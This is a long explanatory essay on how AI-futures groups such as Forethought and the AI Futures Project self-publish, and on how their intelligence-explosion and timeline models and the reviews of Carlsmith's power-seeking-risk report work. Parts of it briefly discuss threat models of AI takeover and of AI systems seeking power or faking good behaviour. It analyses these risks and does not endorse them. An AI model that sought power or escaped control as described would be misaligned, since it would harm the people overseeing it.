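Forethought uses the money it has raised to pay researchers who publish mostly on its own website. Several other groups that study the future of AI work in much the same way, although some also send papers to journals and conferences. No journal editor has to accept the reports they publish on their own websites, so each group decides when a report is ready and how to correct it afterwards.

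### From shared document to web page

Forethought started as a collection of Google Docs. Its founders held seminars to explore the ideas further, and the seminars grew into an organisation, as Forethought explained at its launch. Forethought still holds seminars. Its *Careers* page describes weekly sessions in which staff and collaborators work through confusing ideas at a whiteboard, comment on unfinished drafts together, or talk to outside researchers.

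In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, Lizka Vaintrob describes Forethought's usual research cycle in autumn 2025, when it had nine people, six of them researchers. Someone reads and thinks, writes a reasonably coherent document and collects comments on it. They then write a new document, sometimes after discussing the problem with colleagues. Many ideas go no further. On its *Expression of interest* page, Forethought asks its staff to be especially selective about which ideas they write up in polished form.

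Colleagues are less likely to spot a bad assumption if they all share it. Vaintrob thinks the range of worldviews at Forethought is too narrow, and a researcher who had joined six weeks earlier worried that the group was "a bit of an echo chamber". MacAskill replied that the staff disagree about many things, including how likely AI is to take over and whether to pause its development. Both claims could be right, since people can disagree about a pause while all expecting an intelligence explosion.

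A finished report goes out in several forms. On 11 March 2025 Forethought put *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) on its website and announced it on the forum. It also made a podcast of almost two hours in which MacAskill discusses the paper, and an arXiv version followed in June. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, summarises new research every week or two, and the podcast feed carries interviews and readings of some papers.

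Vaintrob says many of her favourite public pieces by colleagues at Forethought are in podcasts, forum posts and Twitter replies. She would like Forethought to put more of this informal work on its own site, but thinks others there disagree.

### The argument of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could squeeze a century of technological progress into a decade, and that some of the resulting problems would arise before AI could help with them. They disagree with a view often held by people who expect superintelligent AI, that the future depends only on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On this view, people lose control for good if alignment fails, and AI can solve all the other problems if it succeeds.

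Forethought's paper "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happens in ten years. The first atomic bomb would fall three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would not think any faster, so the decade would be like a normal century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

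The case for such a speed-up starts from what they call AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the work AI can do with a given amount of it grows about tenfold a year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4%.

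MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, based on yearly growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. At these rates, AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in about 18 years, so AI effort grows about 80 times faster when measured by doubling time. Their argument doesn't depend on the larger figure, because it only requires total research effort to double about once a year.

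MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort. Their growth model allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. They raise the estimate to 10,000-fold because laboratories and experiments won't multiply as quickly as AI researchers.

They then ask how much AI effort would grow in the ten years after it matches human effort. In their conservative scenario, where companies can no longer make training runs bigger and AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software, AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades.

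The allowance for physical experiments is the easiest step to attack, because it is a round number and some experiments simply take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine stood still, mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could advance enough in a decade to make up a century's progress. But many of the dangers they describe, such as engineered viruses and insect-sized military drones, depend on physical technology that progress in mathematics alone would not produce. They therefore also need their other answer, that simulations and much better experimental design would speed up laboratory science too. Economists who believe in "weak links" would expect the slow steps to hold everything else back.

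The second half of the paper lists "grand challenges", developments that could make the long-run future much better or worse depending on how people handle them. They include AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power by people who control AI, the rights of digital minds, and a race to claim resources in space.

Some of this work can wait. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But a small group might use AI to seize a country before anyone builds a superintelligence, and would then control the superintelligence that others had hoped would help. Rules can also be hard to change once made. The last major space treaty has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027.

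One reason to act early is that nobody yet knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree now to share it, but afterwards the winner would have no reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several other preparations, including letting civil servants use the best AI models and agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

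### Six organisations compared

Forethought publishes less in journals than some similar groups and more on arXiv than others. The staff numbers below are approximate.

| Organisation | Size | Main outputs | Journals, conferences and arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 9 people in autumn 2025 | Long reports, essays, a podcast | Some arXiv papers |
| AI Futures Project | About ten authors in 2026 | Scenarios, timeline models, forecast updates | Very little |
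| AI Impacts | A handful | Surveys of AI researchers, historical case studies | Some surveys in a journal |
| Epoch AI | A few dozen | Data on AI models, benchmarks, growth models | Many arXiv papers, some at conferences |
| Open Philanthropy's worldview-investigations team | A handful, before it closed | Very long reports on growth, timelines and risk | Some reports later on arXiv |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | A few dozen | Policy reports, surveys, academic articles | Regular use of all three |

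The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* as its two major publications. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out what the group thinks should happen instead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The project posts shorter pieces in its newsletter between major publications.

Epoch AI collects a lot of data, so its work suits machine-learning conferences better. NeurIPS accepted its study of how quickly language-model algorithms improve, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use it for one of their growth rates. They take another from Epoch's website, an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. A footnote in the arXiv version gives Epoch's 90% range for 2022 to 2024 as 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

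Open Philanthropy's team wrote reports to help the funder decide where to give its money. Davidson's report on explosive growth was typical. Joe Carlsmith's reports on whether AI systems would seek power or fake good behaviour later appeared on arXiv. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, the team no longer exists. Davidson now works at Forethought, which lists the team among the groups it models itself on.

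Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI publish both through the centre and in journals. The centre published the study of the Baruch Plan as its own report, but Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe published an article on the balance between attack and defence in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019. They argued that as both sides invest more, the attacker often gains at first and the defender gains later. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the two authors in the wrong order and cite the article's page on the centre's website instead of the journal, so readers can't tell from the reference list that the article was peer-reviewed.

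### Speed, length and corrections

An organisation with its own website can publish work as soon as it is finished, without waiting for a journal. Rose Hadshar's page on Forethought's site lists at least four papers she co-wrote that came out between 17 March and 21 May 2025. Forethought had told readers to expect something new every few days because it had built up a backlog since starting work in mid-2024. The papers therefore took longer to write than their dates suggest.

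Authors can also use as much space as they want. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" is 55 pages long before its references, whereas ICML's 2024 call for position papers allowed eight. Some reports need interactive models, which a printed journal could only describe. The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI both have such models on their websites.

Organisations differ in how they record corrections to their online work. The AI Futures Project usually publishes a new post and leaves the old one in place. Its newsletter archive lists twelve posts between 31 December 2025 and 2 October 2026, and five of them updated, clarified or graded earlier forecasts. A reader who finds all the posts can follow how the forecasts changed. Kokotajlo and colleagues also added a note about their median dates to *AI 2027* itself, which is more useful to someone who reads only the original.

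Forethought's page for "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" has no change log. Footnote 174 in the arXiv version is footnote 176 on the website, and a reader can't tell whether someone added two notes or just formatted them differently. The web page's reference list also includes a report on AI-enabled coups that Forethought published five weeks after the paper. Either MacAskill and Moorhouse cited an unpublished draft, or somebody added the entry afterwards. Neither would matter much, but without a change log, readers could also miss a change to an important number.

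One number on Forethought's page needs correcting. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in a decade, but a later passage gives ten-billion-fold for what is apparently the same scenario. The conclusion still holds, because even ten million is a thousand times the increase it requires. A referee might have noticed the discrepancy, although *Global Policy* printed a larger error of this kind in Bostrom's 2013 article. Forethought could correct its page in a few minutes, but only if somebody notices the error.

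### Indexing, archives and selection

Journals send details of each article to the databases that libraries and universities search, and nearly all give it a permanent identifier. A report on a website usually has neither a listing in these databases nor an identifier. Google Scholar finds some of these reports, but a university that judged a researcher by the main citation databases could miss most of what Forethought has published.

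Journals arrange for libraries or preservation services to keep copies in case the publisher closes, but a research group's website lasts only as long as someone maintains it. Small groups close fairly often. Forethought says it was inspired by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and Open Philanthropy's worldview team. None of the three still exists, so someone else now has to keep their reports online.

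Forum copies give some protection, but they depend on the forum's staff. *Moving on from the EA Forum* describes how the team behind the Effective Altruism Forum cut staff time on it from about five full-time positions to about two in 2025. The forum stayed open, and the cut did not cause a further fall in use. But a forum that mainly hosts discussion may not keep every old page working for decades.

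An arXiv copy solves more of these problems because it has a permanent identifier and arXiv keeps earlier versions of revised papers. MacAskill and Moorhouse posted theirs about four months before arXiv's computer-science section stopped considering unreviewed position papers, so moderators there might reject a similar paper now.

When an organisation publishes a report on its own site, no outside editor has chosen it from competing submissions. Readers also can't assume that the rest of the organisation agrees with it. Forethought, for example, says it has no house views and is happy for staff to publish things that their colleagues strongly dispute. This probably makes the work more varied, but readers can learn more from Forethought's name on a report about who wrote it than about whether it is right.

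### Reasons for self-publishing and measures of success

Forethought says it publishes on its own website mainly because of the readers it wants to reach and the subjects it studies. At its launch, it said it wanted to reach "wonk-y folks" in think tanks, companies and government, and to work outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider respectable at a given time. Researchers would be free to publish what they liked. These aims are compatible with peer review, which Forethought allows. In its advertisement for a *(Senior) Research Fellow*, Forethought offered to help new staff publish on its website, podcast and Substack, and said it could also help with academic journals and books.

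Some of Forethought's staff are less keen on academic publishing. In the discussion under Vaintrob's post, one of them listed "mainstream academics who are focused on academic publishing" among the people who might not fit in. MacAskill, a former Oxford philosopher, wrote that he was happier there than in any other job, partly because he could concentrate on ideas instead of meeting unnecessary requirements.

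When Forethought asks for donations, it reports that it published over 20 research papers in its first year and that people had viewed its research more than 100,000 times. The paper count shows that a small team can produce a lot, but Forethought decides what counts as a paper. The view count includes repeat visits and visits by people who left after a paragraph.

Forethought's head has admitted that it is unclear how to estimate the value of such a high-variance bet. In its application to Manifund, Forethought listed the ways it was most likely to fail. It might be too slow, fail to attract good researchers, or have good ideas that nobody acts on. Its research might also miss a crucial consideration or frame a question badly.

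## How the informally published timeline models work

Timeline models are easier to check than most macrostrategy writing because their authors have to state their assumptions as numbers. Much of the debate since 2020 has been about four models published online without peer review. The later models use inputs and methods from the earlier ones, and so have some of the same weaknesses.

### Cotra's biological anchors

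In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her draft ran to more than 200 pages with appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. When she posted it on LessWrong, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that it might contain errors. She asked readers not to spread its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's official view.

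Cotra forecast transformative AI by estimating when somebody could afford to train it. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she based her estimates on biology, because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible.

For her lowest estimate, she compares training an AI to a person growing up. A brain may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and a person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 32, for a total of 10²⁴ operations. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, counts everything that animals' nervous systems computed over the course of evolution.

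Three estimates between the lifetime and evolution estimates assume an artificial neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ over how long the network has to work on a task before it gets feedback on its performance. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with introducing the "time horizons" that forecasters now discuss. Another estimate uses the size of the human genome. Cotra gave 5% weight to the lifetime estimate, 65% to the three neural-network estimates together, and 10% each to the genome and evolution estimates. The last 10% allowed for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

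An AI then becomes affordable when

spending × operations per dollar × improvement in algorithms ≥ operations needed with 2020 algorithms

In Cotra's main scenario, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and this number would double every two and a half years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed.

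Suppose the AI needs 10³⁴ operations. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and better algorithms make them worth about four times as many. That is almost 23 doublings short. Rising spending, falling prices and better algorithms together add about 1.3 doublings a year, so the AI becomes affordable around 2042. If it needs 10³⁶ operations, the date is about 2050, because spending reaches its ceiling before then and growth slows. Cotra's full calculation, with all the anchors, gave a median of about 2050.

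The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI later estimated that better algorithms had halved the computation needed to train language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Eth and Davidson use this figure in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* With this rate and no other changes, the example with 10³⁴ operations gives 2032 instead of 2042.

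Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2023, her median was about 2036, though for a slightly different milestone, AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did remotely.

According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman, who reviewed an early draft, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" handling of the different anchors. The way the anchors are combined affects the uncertainty of the result. Suppose one anchor points to 10³⁰ operations and another to 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. Averaging the two distributions gives a centre of 10³³ and a standard deviation of 4.2 powers of ten. Treating the anchors as two independent measurements of the same quantity gives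 the same centre but half the standard deviation. Averaging makes more sense if at most one anchor is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, rejected the whole method in a December 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the brain's computation doesn't constrain how much an AI would need, because that depends on algorithms nobody has found yet. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI from the date computers could get 20 watts of power. Yudkowsky also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's processing speed in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010.

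Cotra's anchors give widely different dates. The lifetime estimate is 10²⁴ operations, which cost $10 million at 2020 prices, so on that estimate transformative AI was already affordable. On the evolution estimate, the simplified calculation gives about 2070, if computers keep getting cheaper until then. The median depends on the weight given to each anchor, which Cotra had to choose by judgement.

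Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to set bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. If evolution needed 10⁴¹ operations to produce human intelligence without planning, engineers could probably do it with the same amount, so it would be surprising if transformative AI arrived long after that much computation became available. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, but an upper bound later this century supports only the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive before 2100. It gives no reason to expect it in 2050 rather than 2030.

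### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model doesn't include the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Davidson added this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. He based his estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI on the biological anchors, so his dates are at least as uncertain as Cotra's.

As AI Futures Project explains, Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. His central guess was that an AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) to do all of them as to do 20% of them.

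When AI takes over some tasks, human researchers can spend more time on the rest. If AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and if AI does 95%, each gets 20 times as much. As long as AI does its share quickly and cheaply, research speeds up by roughly

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the share of tasks that AI does. Faster research produces better software, which lets AI do more of the tasks, which speeds up research again.

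A much simpler version of the model illustrates the effect. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year and assume that software accounts for half of the progress. Without feedback, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. If AI takes over the remaining tasks at an even rate as effective compute rises, and software progress speeds up according to the formula, the first tenfold increase takes about ten months, the last about two, and the whole process just over two years.

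Davidson's full model also includes rising investment, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited supply of computers for experiments. His median estimate of the time from 20% to full automation was about three years. With his preferred inputs, the model gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. But computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and AI Futures Project says updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

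The 10,000-fold gap is probably the weakest assumption. In the simplified version, a 100-fold gap would take about a year to cross, and a 100-million-fold gap more than four years. Davidson couldn't measure the gap, so he judged it from indirect evidence, such as how animals' abilities vary with brain size.

The model also depends on AI eventually doing every task. If people always had to do the last 5%, the formula would never give more than a 20-fold speed-up, however good AI became at everything else. Later work by Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still cause an intelligence explosion. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

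### When software progress feeds on itself

Eth and Davidson ask what happens after AI automates all software research if the supply of computers stays the same. In their model, progress speeds up only if *r*, the number of software doublings that each doubling of total research effort brings, is above 1.

Eth and Davidson use an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month to show when software progress would speed up or slow down. Two papers are enough to make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If each doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. However many doublings follow, the total stays below eight months, so the software would become infinitely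 good by the end of the eighth month. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop the process long before then.

In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last. With an *r* of 0.7, each takes 35% longer. Even then, if the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. An *r* below 1 would rule out a runaway explosion but not a very eventful first year.

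Forecasters estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most use the estimates from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Its central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. The estimate for image recognition, which has some of the best data, is 1.4.

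Eth and Davidson raised these figures because AI had become more capable as well as more efficient, then lowered them because there would be no new computers to run experiments on. They ended up with a range of about 0.5 to 2. Davidson and Houlden later set out their own adjustments one by one:

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
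| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers can improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| The number of computers for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for new algorithms on ever larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure and a roughly 60% chance that progress would speed up. With a median estimate that full automation would initially make software progress eight times faster, they gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

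The table shows how much the final figure depends on single judgements. Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* in the second row on the basis of small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that step, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow down.

The biggest dispute is about computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume that 1% more computing power raises research output by about 0.67%, while 1% more researchers raise it by only 0.33%. If computing power stops growing, only the second effect is left, so they divide *r* by three. This lowers their central estimates for three areas of AI from 1.2 to 1.9 down to about 0.4 to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allowed for the same problem by reducing *r* from 4 to 3. If they had divided it by three at that step, the final value in the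 table would have been about 0.5.

Ho and Whitfill base the 0.67 on how AI companies divide their research budgets between computers and staff, which would be a good guide in a competitive market. But the bottleneck might be weaker during an explosion, for several reasons. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models it had trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Very capable AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments.

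Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power. In their basic model, researchers could replace it fairly easily. When they accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, which makes realistic experiments need more computing power, they found that researchers could not easily replace it. The data can't show which version is right.

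Economists often describe such bottlenecks with a formula in which extra labour helps less and less if the supply of computers is fixed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explains that, with one plausible setting, even an unlimited number of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and computers start out equally important, the maximum speed-up is 0.5^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* is a negative number that describes how poorly one can replace the other. The maximum is 32 if *ρ* is −0.2 and 2 if *ρ* is −1, the latter being the same limit as in Nordhaus's example of poor substitutes.

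Ho and Whitfill also doubt the data used to estimate *r*. They measure research effort by counting published papers on language processing, but language models also use ideas from computer vision, which this count leaves out. Including that work could push *r* up or down, depending on how fast it grew. When they used OpenAI's spending and staff numbers instead, they got an *r* of about 0.96 before any correction for computers. That method doesn't count what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere, so this estimate is probably too low.

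Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, criticises the equation. In the standard model, any sustained faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that this results from the particular formula, and that other formulas give faster-than-exponential growth without any such date. He also points out that each generation of AI takes time to build the next. If that took at least three months, there could be at most four generations a year, so progress could never become infinite by a fixed date, however much each generation improved. For that to happen, the time between generations would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

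Eth and Davidson anticipated part of this objection. They suggested that if algorithms became 30 times as efficient, developers could use some of the gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. They therefore expected training times to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much such methods can achieve.

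They still consider an explosion possible enough to need urgent preparation. Using Ho and Whitfill's uncorrected range for *r*, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so the paper isn't an independent check on the argument.

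### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo each chose their own inputs for it. The model begins before AI has automated research and continues to superintelligence. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

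The December version estimates when this milestone will arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an automated coder would have and how the trend will continue. The model then estimates when there will be enough effective compute to reach that time horizon, taking into account that growth in computing power may slow and that AI will speed up its own development.

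The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo thought the growth was superexponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking less effective compute than the last, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. With an exponential trend and the same other inputs, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. He also wasn't sure whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of a month or a hundred years.

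In the AI Futures Model, progress after the automated coder arrives depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The model compares how quickly AI's taste improves with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's inputs, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed quicker than the last in 38% of simulations, whereas Davidson and Houlden had put the chance of accelerating progress at about 60%. The model also includes growth in computing power, which can keep progress fast even when improvements in taste aren't enough.

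The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". The forecasters also adjust the model's results. In December, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

Kokotajlo said at the time that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, if there were good data on it. Eight months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added this method to the model, along with another based on AI companies' revenue. They also published a simple version that needs three numbers.

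In the simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. The number of months until the automated coder arrives is

*D* × log₂((*T* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1))

where *U* is the uplift now, *T* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and *D* is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for *U*, 20 for *T* and 5 months for *D*. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

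Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |

The target affects the date least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by only four months, while forecasters' disagreements about the other two numbers can move the date by a year or more.

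The evidence for those two numbers is thin. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose 2 after also considering a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

The doubling time comes largely from surveys at Anthropic in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 thus grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues raised this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo raised it again to 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

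Lifland and colleagues accept that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but point out that this wouldn't affect the trend much unless the overestimate had grown. It may have grown, because the staff had just started using an impressive new model when they answered the later survey.

In the full model, the doubling time gets shorter as AI takes over more coding, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give to uplift, revenue and time horizons. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The forecasters disagreed more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. All these dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can, so a government that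 slowed them down would not prove the forecasts wrong.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods gave him almost the same date, which struck him. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about computing power. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift numbers. The agreement is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than agreement between three forecasts by people who hadn't seen each other's work.

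The August version also changed the assumptions about what happens after AI automates research. It now includes the time needed to train a new model before anyone can use a software improvement, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Ord's argument about the time between generations supports the same conclusion.

### Few data points and many judgements

Scarce data limit these forecasts, and better mathematics would not improve them much. The formulas are mostly simple. Cotra had only one example of human-level intelligence to work from. Ho and Whitfill had an average growth rate for software rather than yearly figures, so they had to assume steady progress. The uplift trend depends heavily on what one company's staff reported over seven months. Forecasters filled the gaps with judgement, and in every model a reasonable change to one or two judgements can move the date by years or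 turn an explosion into a slowdown.

The models also share some of their evidence. Davidson took his estimate of the computation needed from Cotra, and much of the work on *r* uses Epoch AI's figures. Several models may therefore agree because they share the same error.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further modelling. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and measuring how many useful algorithms each group finds. They also want to test how often ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their post doubted this was the right approach and would rather study what prevents AI from doing particular research tasks.

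The largest experiments would need as much computing power as training one of the best AI models, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies also hold much of the data that forecasters lack. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they split research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because estimates of *r* depend on that split.

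## Checks before publication in place of peer review

People who write timeline models and similar reports usually ask others to check their work. Most share a draft online so that colleagues and outside experts can comment in the margins. Some organisations also commission written reviews, occasionally paying the reviewers, and a few publish them. Open Philanthropy has encouraged authors to show readers where their reports are weakest.

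### Reasoning transparency

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote its guidance on "reasoning transparency", which means making it easy for readers to tell how far a report should change their minds. He recommends that writers open with a summary that links to the detailed arguments, point out which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it.

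An author can express confidence in words such as "likely" or in numbers. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser said he had found about 70 reviews of the evidence and thought the list fairly complete. In a footnote, he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews that met certain conditions. Someone else could check this by repeating the search.

Muehlhauser wants authors to say what kind of support they have for a claim, whether a careful reading of studies they are qualified to judge or only a vague impression from conversations, and to admit what they did not check. He introduced one claim about a method of measuring sleep with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", because he had read summaries of the research but not the original studies. He notes that scientific papers rarely contain such phrases. In a report on consciousness, he told readers that he had held his four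 main assumptions before he began, so they shouldn't treat the assumptions as findings.

When authors flag their doubts, readers can better decide which claims to distrust, but nobody else has to check the work. Authors can't flag mistakes they haven't noticed, and readers may trust those claims more because the author was candid about other doubts.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy's most thorough published set of outside reviews is probably the one for *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joe Carlsmith, who worked there. Carlsmith estimated the probability that humanity would permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems that nobody could control. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%.

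Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review the draft. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked what they found unclear or unconvincing and what probabilities they would give. Their answers went to Carlsmith by default, but they could also comment privately to one of his colleagues, much as a referee can write confidentially to an editor.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the results in December 2021, eight months after the draft, and later added more. There are now twelve individual reviews, ten of them by named people. Seven reviewers gave a lower overall probability than Carlsmith:

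- David Thorstad, 0.00002%
- an anonymous academic computer scientist, less than 0.001%
- Ben Garfinkel, 0.4%
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, 0.5%
- the philosopher David Wallace, 2%
- an anonymous software engineer at an AI research team, 2%
- the philosopher Christian Tarsney, 3.5%

The other five gave higher estimates: Neel Nanda 9%, the philosopher Ben Levinstein 12%, Eli Lifland 30%, Daniel Kokotajlo 65%, and Nate Soares more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the report clear and well-reasoned but said its 5% estimate was much too low.

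The median of the twelve estimates is about 3%, but the highest is almost four million times the lowest. The probabilities for each premise show where some of the reviewers disagreed. The last column gives the combined view of 21 superforecasters. The forecasting company Good Judgment collected their reviews with money from Open Philanthropy.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
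|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 30% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
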